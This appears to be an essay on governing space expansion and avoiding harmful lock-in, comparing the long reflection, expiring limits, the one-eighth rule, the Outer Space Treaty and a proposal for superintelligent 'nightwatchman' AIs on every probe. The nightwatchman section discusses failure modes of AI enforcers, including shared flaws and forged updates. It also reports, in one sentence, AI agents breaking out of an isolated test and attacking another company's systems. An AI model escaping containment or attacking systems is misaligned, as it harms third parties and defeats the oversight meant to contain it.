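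The direct launches that Armstrong and Sandberg propose would weaken Hanson's argument, because they leave few generations at the frontier. But the race would then take place at home, among whoever had launchers, and might be over in days.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers a slower kind of competition, between beings who spend some of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as art, play and friendship, and beings who put everything into survival and reproduction. While one population doubles 70 times, another that grows 10 per cent more slowly doubles 63 times and ends up 128 times smaller. In one of his scenarios, life becomes unending work. In another, people hand over more and more of their mental functions to efficient specialised programs, until the economy is complex and productive but nobody in it is conscious. He argues that under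 some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls such a result an "evolutionary future", meaning one in which competition moves the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture, which spread without anyone deciding that humanity should adopt it. He names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. He thinks people have neglected the last of these and tend to overestimate how likely humanity is to choose its future at all.

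Assadi's point connects the two kinds of lock-in. If a star's owners can't lose it, they can spend their time on music or raise few children without being pushed out by faster-growing neighbours. The security that would make an unfair allocation permanent would therefore also protect people from the competition Bostrom fears. But it would not help at the frontier, because an empty star has no defenders. Under finders keepers, Hanson's race could decide who got the stars, and defence dominance could then make the result permanent.

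Defence dominance wouldn't end competition within a star system either. Its inhabitants could still outbreed or outwork each other, and their rulers would have to decide whether to let them.

### What one rogue system could do

Secure borders would also protect people who did terrible things. Forethought lists three ways one star system could harm the rest even if it could never conquer them. These include reckless expansion of the kind Hanson describes and suffering on an enormous scale, for example if the system's rulers filled their computers with digital minds in pain. The neighbours might know about the suffering and be unable to intervene.

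The third is a physical catastrophe that spreads. The usual example is vacuum decay. Physicists think that empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough event could tip a small region into a lower state, and a bubble of altered space would then grow at almost the speed of light and destroy all the matter it reached. Nobody could see it coming, because its light would arrive almost no earlier than the bubble itself.

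Nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible, or whether any technology could trigger it. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays had already collided at higher energies than foreseeable particle accelerators would reach, apparently without harm. This is good evidence that accelerators are safe, but weaker evidence that a civilisation able to concentrate the output of many stars could not trigger decay. The expansion of the universe would limit the damage, because a bubble of decayed vacuum could never reach galaxies beyond the cosmic horizon.

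If each of N systems has an independent probability p of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the last column of the table, N is roughly the number of systems in a whole galaxy.

| Chance for each system | 1,000 systems | 1 billion systems | 100 billion systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | Nearly certain | Nearly certain |
| One in a billion | One in a million | 63% | Nearly certain |
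| One in a trillion | One in a billion | 0.1% | 9.5% |

To keep the total risk for a galaxy below 1 per cent, each star system's chance of going wrong would have to stay below about one in 10 trillion for as long as civilisation lasted. Forethought concludes that with billions of galaxies, each containing millions of slowly diverging star systems, some systems will inevitably go wrong.

This matters most for a disaster that one system could inflict on all the others. Suffering is different because it adds up across systems. If one system in a million became a place of torment, a billion systems would contain about a thousand such places. The suffering would be on a scale nobody has ever seen, but 99.9999 per cent of systems would have escaped it. Someone who weighs good lives against bad ones might still think the expansion worthwhile, but the near-certainty of some torment would rule it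 out for anyone who believes that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for torture.

The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent, which is doubtful, partly because all the systems have the same laws of physics. If there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody could ever trigger vacuum decay, the total risk can't exceed 10 per cent, however many systems there are.

The systems might also have similar rulers. Suppose exact copies of one AI rule a billion systems, and the AI has a one in a million chance of having a fatal flaw. Then either all the systems fail or none do. The expected number of failures is 1,000, the same as if each system had an independent one in a million chance of failing, but the probability of at least one failure falls from near certainty to one in a million. Uniformity would therefore greatly reduce the risk of vacuum decay, since one failure is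 enough to cause it. It would not change the expected number of places of torment, but there would be a small chance that they were everywhere.

That protection would require almost perfect uniformity. If 99 per cent of the systems ran the shared design and the other 1 per cent drifted away from it, 10 million systems would still be independent. At the same odds, about ten of them would fail.

Careful thinkers with very different values might agree that there are good reasons not to destroy the universe, and this agreement might provide some protection. The chance that any one system would destroy it might then be far below one in a trillion. However, it could still happen by accident, and a few people might sincerely believe that a universe containing suffering would be better empty.

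Staying at home might not help much either. If Hanson and colleagues are right that other civilisations already control nearly half of the universe's volume, those civilisations have run the same risks on the same scale. Restraint by our descendants would remove only their own contribution to the risk. Our survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because a bubble that reached us would have left no one alive to observe it.

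### Would dispersal do more good than harm?

Many people who hope for a wide expansion want different groups to leave and live in their own ways. Independent societies could try more kinds of life than any single government would allow, and a tyranny in one society wouldn't rule the others.

Suppose any government has a 30 per cent chance of turning out terrible, whether it rules one star or all of them. If one government rules everything, there is a 30 per cent chance that the whole future is terrible. If a thousand independent governments each rule an equal share, about 300 will be terrible, and there is practically no chance that all will be. The expected share of the future that is terrible is 30 per cent in both cases.

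Someone who simply adds up good and bad would be indifferent between a single government and a thousand. Someone who most wants to ensure that something good survives should prefer the thousand. But a single government offers a 70 per cent chance of a future with no terrible regimes, compared with almost no chance under a thousand governments. If a terrible government could also destroy the others, for instance through vacuum decay, the good governments in a dispersed civilisation would survive only if no terrible one did so.

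The chance of a terrible result might differ between rule by one all-powerful ruler and rule by many local governments. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become dictators of the world are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. If so, one all-powerful ruler would be worse on average than a typical local government, which strengthens the case for dispersal. But a race at the frontier would also favor certain kinds of people as rulers, and some of Hanson's hasty settlers might be no better.

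Dispersal protects diversity only if the settlers are diverse to begin with. If one country or company controlled all the launchers, it could send the same constitution and the same AI to every star. However many settlements there were, they would be alike, at least until they began to drift apart. The outcome of the earlier contest for the Earth and the Sun would therefore determine how much diversity dispersal could protect.

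People under a bad government could escape to a better one only if their own government let them leave. If defenders had a strong advantage, no outsider could force it to let them go. If attackers had the advantage, neighbours might be able to rescue the victims, but a conqueror could also take the systems that were doing well.

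## Which arrangements would keep the future open, and what would they themselves fix?

To keep choices open for later generations, somebody has to stop other people from closing them. Anyone with enough power to do that across the solar system could also abuse that power or refuse to give it up. Some proposals would therefore delay the decision about space, and others would put part of space off limits or let settlers leave under supervision. Each proposal would still fix something, even if it only fixed who does the supervising.

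### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill suggest that humanity should think before it expands. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which MichaelA (2020) quotes in *Quotes about the long reflection*, describes a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out "what is ultimately of value" and only then decides whether to spread to the stars. Ord has suggested that centuries might be enough, while MacAskill has mentioned a million years.

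In Ord's version, humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then reflects, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its potential. Ordinary life and other large projects would continue during the reflection. The reflection would keep open nearly every use of the galaxies, and even a million-year delay would put only about 0.02 per cent of them out of reach.

The reflection works only if everyone waits. If one group launched self-copying probes in the first century, the other groups would reach their conclusions about distant galaxies too late to act on them. So the reflection needs either a world government or an agreement that every power able to launch probes enforces on the others and on its own citizens.

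Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objects that a government strong enough to ban everyone from expanding might never lift the ban. Its officials would owe their jobs to the ban, and they could always say that the reflection wasn't finished. Not expanding would then be locked in, even though nobody had concluded that it was best.

The risk grows with the length of the reflection. Suppose a faction has a 1 per cent chance each century of taking over the government and making the ban permanent. A reflection of 10,000 years would then have about a 37 per cent chance of ending as planned. A million-year reflection would have a 90 per cent chance only if the risk were about one in 95,000 per century.

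Even a very long ban would do little damage if it eventually ended. If the government collapsed after 10,000 years, 99.9998 per cent of the galaxies would still be within reach. Hanson doubts that institutions can keep their values for very long, which makes a permanent ban seem less likely. But a government could change its values many times and still keep its monopoly on launches, and loyal AI systems might make that monopoly very hard to break. His objection is therefore strongest if the arguments for stable AI-run institutions are right.

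A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* thinks the dispute is about values. The commenter says Hanson has little wish to make the far future good by present human standards, so he sees the drawbacks of a long reflection and not much benefit. That may explain his enthusiasm for competition, but his prediction about the government could be right whatever he values.

Other critics doubt that the stages can be kept separate. According to the reference entry *Long reflection*, Hanson and Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argue that people would have to settle some of the reflection's questions to become safe enough to begin it. For example, a world government that prevented anyone from building dangerous weapons would already have decided a great deal about privacy and political power. The entry adds that reducing the risk of catastrophe unavoidably trades off against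 keeping moral options open, so it may be a mistake to give either complete priority.

### Limits that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill also favours temporary or conditional limits on the use of space resources. He shares Davidson's concern that a brief technological lead could become permanent in space. A limit that lasted until others caught up would remove much of that danger without settling who should eventually own those resources.

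A limit like this requires much less agreement than a long reflection. People need to agree only on a date or a condition they can check, such as whether several countries can build self-copying factories, rather than on when moral philosophy is finished.

*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes that any major new institution should have to be reauthorised after a fixed period. Its model is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and after five years its members started to negotiate definitive ones, which took effect four years later. Other countries were more willing to join because they knew the first terms, which favoured the United States, were temporary.

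The default matters a great deal. Suppose that a ban on interstellar launches lapses unless its members renew it every ten years, and that each renewal has a 95 per cent chance of passing. The ban then has about a 36 per cent chance of surviving its first 20 renewals, and anyone who wants to launch can make it lapse by obstructing a vote. If the ban instead continues until its members vote to end it, it again faces Hanson's problem.

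Letting the ban lapse by accident is usually a worse mistake than ending it too late, because people can still end an overlong ban but can't call back probes that have begun to build. This is a reason to have the ban continue by default. To keep it from becoming permanent, its founders could have the majority needed to end it fall over time, say from 90 per cent of members in the first century to a simple majority by the fifth. They could also put the ships that enforce the ban under a different body from the one that decides when it ends, though the two might still collude.

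Intelsat's members could wait nine years for final terms because no rival could capture the whole market in the meantime. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that countries are unlikely to agree to serious delays in space, since companies expect large profits there and governments worry about surveillance and rivals' weapons. It describes early agreements on how to allocate property, settle disputes and restrict weapons as more promising. Such rules are easiest to agree on while nobody knows who will benefit, but that is also when people know least about what they are deciding.

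MacAskill hopes society can reach what he calls "viatopia", a state in which civilisation is on course for a near-best future without having chosen which one. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, people with different moral views could flourish, and they would make major decisions carefully with many options still open. Unlike a utopian plan, which specifies the future to aim for, viatopia specifies only the conditions society would need to find a good one.

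Viatopia doesn't require a single pause or a world government, so Hanson's objection applies to it less directly. A viatopia might allow asteroid mining, experiments with new political systems and perhaps a few settlements. But people would need some idea of good decision-making to tell whether they had reached viatopia. A religious community that believes it already knows how to live might see endless open-mindedness as aimless, while a democrat and a supporter of expert rule could disagree about which institutions would lead to a good future. Viatopia is also only an aim, so somebody still has to choose the laws and treaties that would bring it about.

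### Leaving seven-eighths alone

The astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed in 2019 that people should use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable material while economic growth remains exponential, and leave the rest as wilderness.

The proposed limit is an eighth because people tend to notice exponential growth too late. Once an economy has used an eighth of a resource, it takes only three more doublings to exhaust it. At 3.5 per cent growth a year, each doubling takes about 20 years. Starting from today's small use of space resources, people might take around 400 years to use the first eighth, and then have just 60 years to change course before nothing was left.

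A limit of one-eighth would restrict growth surprisingly little. Elvis and Milligan estimate that an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times all the iron ore reserves known on Earth. An eighth of the Sun's output would let humanity's energy use double about 41 times, compared with 44 times for all of it.

But an eighth gives 60 years of warning only at that growth rate. The table shows how much shorter the warning is if self-copying machines make industry grow faster.

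| Time for use to double | Time from one-eighth to exhaustion | Limit that would give 60 years of warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 60 years | One-eighth |
| 5 years | 15 years | One part in 4,096 |
| 1 year | 3 years | About one part in a billion billion |

Three years would be quick for negotiating a successor to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, but in a fast expansion nothing would be left to protect by then. A limit would have to take effect automatically, or start when a far smaller fraction of the resources had been used.

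Expansion between galaxies works differently, because settlers moving at a constant speed fill a volume that grows with the cube of time. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, they would fill the first eighth of the volume in half the total time. Filling the rest would take just as long, which for the reachable universe means billions of years.

A reserve also needs a definition of what it protects. Mercury has only about 6 per cent of the combined mass of Mercury, Venus and Mars, so a rule protecting seven-eighths of that combined mass would let someone dismantle all of Mercury. Protecting seven-eighths of each planet would prevent that, but a planet with an eighth of its rock removed is hardly wilderness. The best reserve for later scientists would probably include whole worlds of each kind.

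The rule also leaves open who may use the first eighth. If the fastest miners took all of it, countries that industrialised later would find the rest closed to them and might fairly conclude that the early miners had introduced conservation when it suited them. Reserving shares for latecomers would help, but it would make the rule harder to negotiate.

A permanent reserve could be a serious mistake on some moral views. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a civilisation confined to an eighth of the galaxies could never achieve more than an eighth of the value possible. A reserve that later people could open after careful thought would mostly preserve their choice, but if it were too easy to open, it would last only until someone wanted its resources.

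### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the nearest thing to a constitution for space. Nations may not claim sovereignty over any part of space or appropriate it by use or occupation. They may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on other worlds, and they may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes. Governments must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so if a company wanted to launch a self-copying probe, some government would already have a legal duty to supervise it.

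In *Why current space race could turn fatal*, Steer defends the treaty against people who call it outdated. She compares it to a national constitution, which lays down broad principles and leaves technical matters to rules that are easier to change. That combination is attractive for a long expansion, because nobody in 1967 could have written good rules for machines that copy themselves.

Most of those detailed rules don't exist yet. Whether companies may own what they mine is disputed, though an American law of 2015 allows US citizens to. No clause specifies how much of an asteroid a company can remove before it has in effect appropriated the asteroid. *Governance Without A New Government*, a set of slides by the campaigner Dennis O'Brien for his Space Treaty Project, compares the situation to the age of imperialism and lists the unsettled role of private companies among the dangers.

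Military rules have gaps too. Monocle's *Is it a bird?* points out that the treaty doesn't prohibit all military activity in space or give detailed rules for attacks on satellites. China, Russia, the United States and India have all tested anti-satellite weapons. The United Nations General Assembly set up a working group for 2025 to 2028 to make non-binding recommendations on preventing an arms race in space.

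The treaty locks in very little, because any country can leave it with a year's notice. A year is short if dismantling Mercury takes 31 years. A government could obey the treaty for decades, while doing so required little sacrifice, then give notice when its factories were ready.

### Giving out the galaxies in stages

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, offers a much more specific plan. It recommends that the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, publish all AI research and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The project calls this a recommendation rather than a prediction and lists its plan for governing space under "Speculative Analysis".

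The space plan would distribute claims to resources beyond Earth broadly and let people sell them. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical essay, describes several safeguards that the AI Futures Project considers. People might have to wait a while before selling, which the plan describes as somewhat paternalistic. One version would reserve 10 per cent of the resources for people who had behaved altruistically. Another would allocate 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on. The scenario also includes universal rights, such as protection from slavery and torture, that apply in every galaxy, whoever owns it.

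Allocating resources in stages leaves later people some of the decisions and a chance to correct earlier rounds. If there were ten equal shares, the first allocated after 10 years and each of the others at ten times the previous date, half of the resources would have owners after 100,000 years. The last share would be allocated after 10 billion years, when cosmic expansion would have moved most of the galaxies reachable today out of reach. A better timetable would finish much sooner, perhaps within tens of millions of years.

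The critical essay objects mainly to letting people sell their galaxies freely. It compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s. Ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had taken control. Similarly, people's wealth at the time of sale could decide who owned the galaxies forever. The essay argues that unequal ownership would matter even if everyone were rich by today's standards, because someone with a thousand galaxies would have about a thousand times as much free energy as someone with one, and could use it to live about a thousand times as long.

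The essay suggests making the shares impossible to sell, lease or pledge as collateral, as with most American pension rights. That would stop a few buyers from accumulating everything, but it would also stop someone who wanted to live quietly on Earth from trading a distant galaxy for something she valued. It would also lock in the first allocation, so if the first count left out digital people, no later trade could correct the omission.

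Its other suggestion is to allocate only the space within 1,000 light-years now, and to allocate each further shell of 1,000 light-years through a later competition or civic process. The first region would contain roughly ten million stars, a far smaller commitment than a tenth of all the galaxies. But decisions sent from home can't travel faster than light. If settlers leave at 99 per cent of the speed of light and never stop, people at home gain only about ten extra years to decide for each shell. If people there instead take a thousand years over each shell, their decision about the hundredth goes out after 100,000 years and arrives after 200,000, so the settlers advance at half the speed of light.

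The essay suggests treating all the clones of one person as a single owner, so that people can't claim larger shares by copying themselves. That would work for exact copies on the day of the count, but after a century of separate lives the clones might be as different as siblings.

A more basic doubt is whether property rights will survive the creation of superintelligence. *On owning galaxies* argues that assuming they will shows a lack of imagination, and that human extinction would be less surprising. An allocation has no effect on anyone able to ignore it, so the plan depends on enforcement at every star. The AI Futures Project suggests an AI guard for that purpose.

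### A nightwatchman on every probe

In August 2026, Forethought developed that suggestion into a proposal for every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI. The AI would enforce a code against seizing other people's property, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and otherwise let settlers govern themselves. Its job would be narrow, like that of the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people from force, theft and broken contracts.

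A guard has to travel with the settlers because a distant government would learn of a crime too late. For comparison, Forethought mentions that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months. A message from even the nearest star would take more than four years.

The nightwatchman would keep an overwhelming military advantage in its star system. It would monitor industrial growth and the creation of other superintelligent systems, making sure that those systems either shared its aims or couldn't interfere with it. No probe could leave the star system without carrying another copy of the nightwatchman. If settlers in two star systems wanted to make a binding bargain, they could ask their nightwatchmen to check that both sides kept it. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen could collect taxes for shared projects such as scientific research.

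All of this has to begin before the first dangerous probe leaves, because a guard sent later might never catch up or might arrive too weak to take control. Forethought would delay expansion while people designed the guard and agreed on the code, perhaps until technology was nearly mature. Whoever controls launches from Earth could impose the requirement. Forethought's podcast with Parrack and Davidson suggests that American dominance in space launch could shape a bargain between the United States and China. Such a bargain might be the best chance to agree on the rule, though the stronger party could also use it to write the code alone. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* puts a single AI of this type at the centre of a treaty between the two countries.

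Forethought calls its proposal "a lock-in event". A code that forbade too much, or was too hard to change, could stop moral and social progress. Criminals would find ways round a code that forbade too little, and might rewrite one that was too easy to change. Forethought still thinks the proposal may come close to the least lock-in that could prevent a catastrophe. It compares the nightwatchman with a wise AI that made every important decision, and with a plan to fill the universe with one kind of happy experience, both of which would leave settlers much less to decide.

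How much lock-in is necessary depends on which dangers are real. In a note to the proposal, Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that a mature civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. If nobody could ever trigger it, the nightwatchman would be needed mainly to prevent suffering and wasteful races for territory, and an occasional failure there wouldn't destroy everything.

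#### Who could change the code

The nightwatchmen would accept updates from legitimate authorities. They would all begin to enforce a new prohibition if everyone voted for it, and they would all learn to look for a new way to destroy the universe if scientists found one. Forethought expects few updates about new ways to destroy the universe, since people should have learned most of the relevant physics before leaving.

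In practice, however, a vote could not include everyone. A vote from Andromeda would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and most colonies in a fast expansion could never both send a vote to Earth and hear the result. Forethought accepts that distant settlements would eventually stop receiving messages. Long before then, a vote counted on Earth would mostly reflect the views of people near Earth and would bind people who had no say.

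Letting each galaxy update its own nightwatchmen would be fairer, but then one galaxy could legalise an experiment that destroyed its neighbours. A compromise would let galaxies change local rules about property and taxes, but not the ban on destroying the universe. Suffering is the hardest case because its victims might be digital minds that can't vote in any galaxy.

Whoever controls the nightwatchmen's updates controls every star system. An attacker who forged one valid message could turn all the nightwatchmen against the settlers they were meant to protect. Forethought could reduce that risk by allowing fewer updates, but honest mistakes would then be harder to repair.

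#### One flaw everywhere

The second danger Forethought identifies is a flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen. Since each has overwhelming power in its own system, one bug could ruin every settlement at once. Giving the nightwatchmen different designs would limit the damage, but each extra design adds another chance of a flaw that lets one system destroy the rest.

Putting three guards of different designs in every system, and letting them act only by majority, might work better. If each design had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least two were flawed would be only about 0.03 per cent. But this assumes that a flawed guard couldn't disable the other two, and that the designers hadn't made the same mistake in all three.

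Forethought thinks a nightwatchman might need to monitor every large industrial facility, and it concedes that some people would find this incompatible with freedom or privacy. It suggests weaker checks for minor offences such as avoiding taxes. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had separated the galaxies, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. Most of the people who ever live might live after that, though nothing would then protect them from cruel rulers in their own galaxy.

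The proposal depends on a guarantee that nobody can currently give. Forethought expects that engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably enforce a narrow code and do nothing else. If they can't, it says of the proposal, "we would probably oppose it". A proof can show that a program follows its specification, but the specification would have to define "property", "suffering" and "interference" for societies that don't exist yet. An AI guard that applied those definitions too rigidly would be dangerous, but if it could reinterpret them, its code would no longer be narrow. Developers have already failed to enforce far simpler rules. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly isolated test and attacked another company's systems.

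### When is a permanent rule a good thing?

Keeping every option open would mean letting later generations legalize slavery. Few people want that, so the question is which rules deserve protection from later majorities, and how much.

Some existing constitutions protect certain rules from amendment. Germany's forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity. Its drafters included this rule after the Nazis had dismantled a democracy largely through its own laws. The American constitution shows how such protection can go wrong. Until 1808, it barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. It still bars any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, so Wyoming has as many senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people. Neither protection had much to do with justice. The framers included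 both to win over states that might not otherwise have joined.

A rough test of whether to protect a rule from removal is to compare the expected losses from two mistakes. Let q be the chance that, without protection, somebody would wrongly remove the rule, and L the loss if they did. Let m be the chance that the rule is itself mistaken, and C the loss from being stuck with it. Protection is worthwhile if qL is greater than mC.

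One possible rule is that nobody may seize a star system or a government in a way that others could never reverse. Suppose q is 20 per cent and L is 100, because the seizure would be permanent. If the chance that the rule is mistaken (m) is 5 per cent, and the loss from keeping a mistaken rule (C) is 10, then qL is 20 and mC is only 0.5. Another possible rule is a permanent ban on leaving the solar system. Lifting it wrongly might be just as bad, so qL is again 20. But if there is a 50 per cent chance that the ban is a mistake, and keeping it would then forfeit a future worth 100, mC is 50. The ban may be a good temporary rule, but it shouldn't be permanent.

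By this test, basic rights are good candidates. People who lose the freedom to speak or organise struggle to regain it, so L is large, and a society that protects speech too generously can usually limit the harm in other ways. People who agree about little else support a right against torture, so m is small. Property rights in galaxies are much weaker candidates, because people disagree about who deserves them and an unfair allocation could deprive nearly everyone except the owners.

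The wording matters as much as the rule. A ban on "torture" might leave out digital minds if the founders thought that only animals could suffer, and a very broad ban might forbid medical treatments that hurt. Founders could fix the purpose of a right and let later people improve its definition. A hostile court could then define the right so narrowly that it protected no one, but fixed wording would almost certainly fail in a society of minds that the founders had never imagined.

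### Can a rule protect revision and still be open to revision?

The most modest thing to lock in would be the ability to change everything else. People could then choose any economy, religion or plan for the stars, provided they left their successors able to choose again.

An arrangement that lets people change any rule faces an old puzzle in constitutional law, which the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross discussed in 1969. Suppose a constitution says that a two-thirds vote can change any rule. If this applies to the voting rule itself, a two-thirds majority can use it once to abolish all later votes. If it doesn't, nobody can change the voting rule, even if it turns out to exclude half the population.

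Most constitutions compromise by making important changes slow. For example, a change to the revision rule might need to win five votes spread over a century. If a would-be tyrant's faction has a 10 per cent chance of winning each vote, independently of the others, it has a one in 100,000 chance of winning all five. A justified reform with an 80 per cent chance in each vote has a 33 per cent chance of winning all five, and about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

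Even with this protection, the risk adds up over very long periods. A faction that tried every century for a million years would have about a 9.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one success would be enough. Requiring a sixth vote would cut that chance to about 1 per cent, while a justified reform's chance in each attempt would fall only from 33 to 26 per cent. On these assumptions, a society can gain a lot of security by giving up a little flexibility.

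The weak assumption is that the votes are independent. A faction that wins the first vote may use its power to arrest opponents, control the news or create loyal voters. If winning the first vote raised its chance of winning each later one to 90 per cent, each attempt would have a 6.6 per cent chance of success, and the faction would have about an even chance of succeeding within a thousand years. Delay protects the rule only if somebody other than the winners controls the courts, the voting system and the weapons during the delay.

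A voting procedure isn't enough by itself to keep the future open. Later people could have the right to change course but lack the resources to do it, because every star was already in use. Their predecessors might also have designed them never to want a change. A rule that protected revision would therefore have to preserve some unused matter, limit control over the values of newly created people, and stop any one power from monopolising force. Each of these requirements is controversial. Parents and churches would have less say over the values they pass on, and owners of galaxies couldn't use all of their matter.

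The rule also isn't neutral between moral views. Someone who believed that a distant society was torturing billions of digital minds might want to take irreversible control of it at once. The rule would make her wait, and its defenders would have to admit that minds suffered because of the delay.

So the rule can be secure against small groups and brief passions while still letting large, lasting majorities correct it. It can't be perfectly secure, because bad people could try to use any process that lets good people repair it. These protections also wouldn't restrain a power that already controlled the means of enforcement.

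### The proposals compared

| Arrangement | What it keeps open | What it fixes | Who could set it up | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Nearly every use of the galaxies | A ban on expansion, and the power that enforces it | A world government, or all the powers able to launch | Someone defects early, or the government never ends the ban |
| Temporary or conditional limits | Who will own space resources | A default that applies until a date or condition | A treaty among the leading powers | Members let the limit lapse, or can't agree to end it |
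| Viatopia | Which good future to aim for | A view of what counts as good decision-making | Many institutions, without a single founder | People disagree about whether they have reached it |
| One-eighth rule | Seven-eighths of the solar system's materials | A ceiling on use, and perhaps the first miners' advantage | Spacefaring countries, before industry grows quickly | Fast growth passes the ceiling before anyone reacts |
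| Outer Space Treaty | Sovereignty over other worlds | Broad principles, with a year's notice to leave | Already in force | Members exploit its gaps or withdraw |
| AI 2040 space plan | Later rounds of allocation | Ownership of each share, once given out | The United States and China, with other countries | Buyers accumulate the claims, or nobody enforces them |
| Nightwatchman | How each star system governs itself | A universal code and an unbeatable enforcer | Whoever controls launches from Earth | A shared flaw, a forged update or a badly worded code |
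| Protected power of revision | Every other rule | The procedure for change, and whatever people need to use it | The founders of any lasting government | A faction wins once and controls the later votes |
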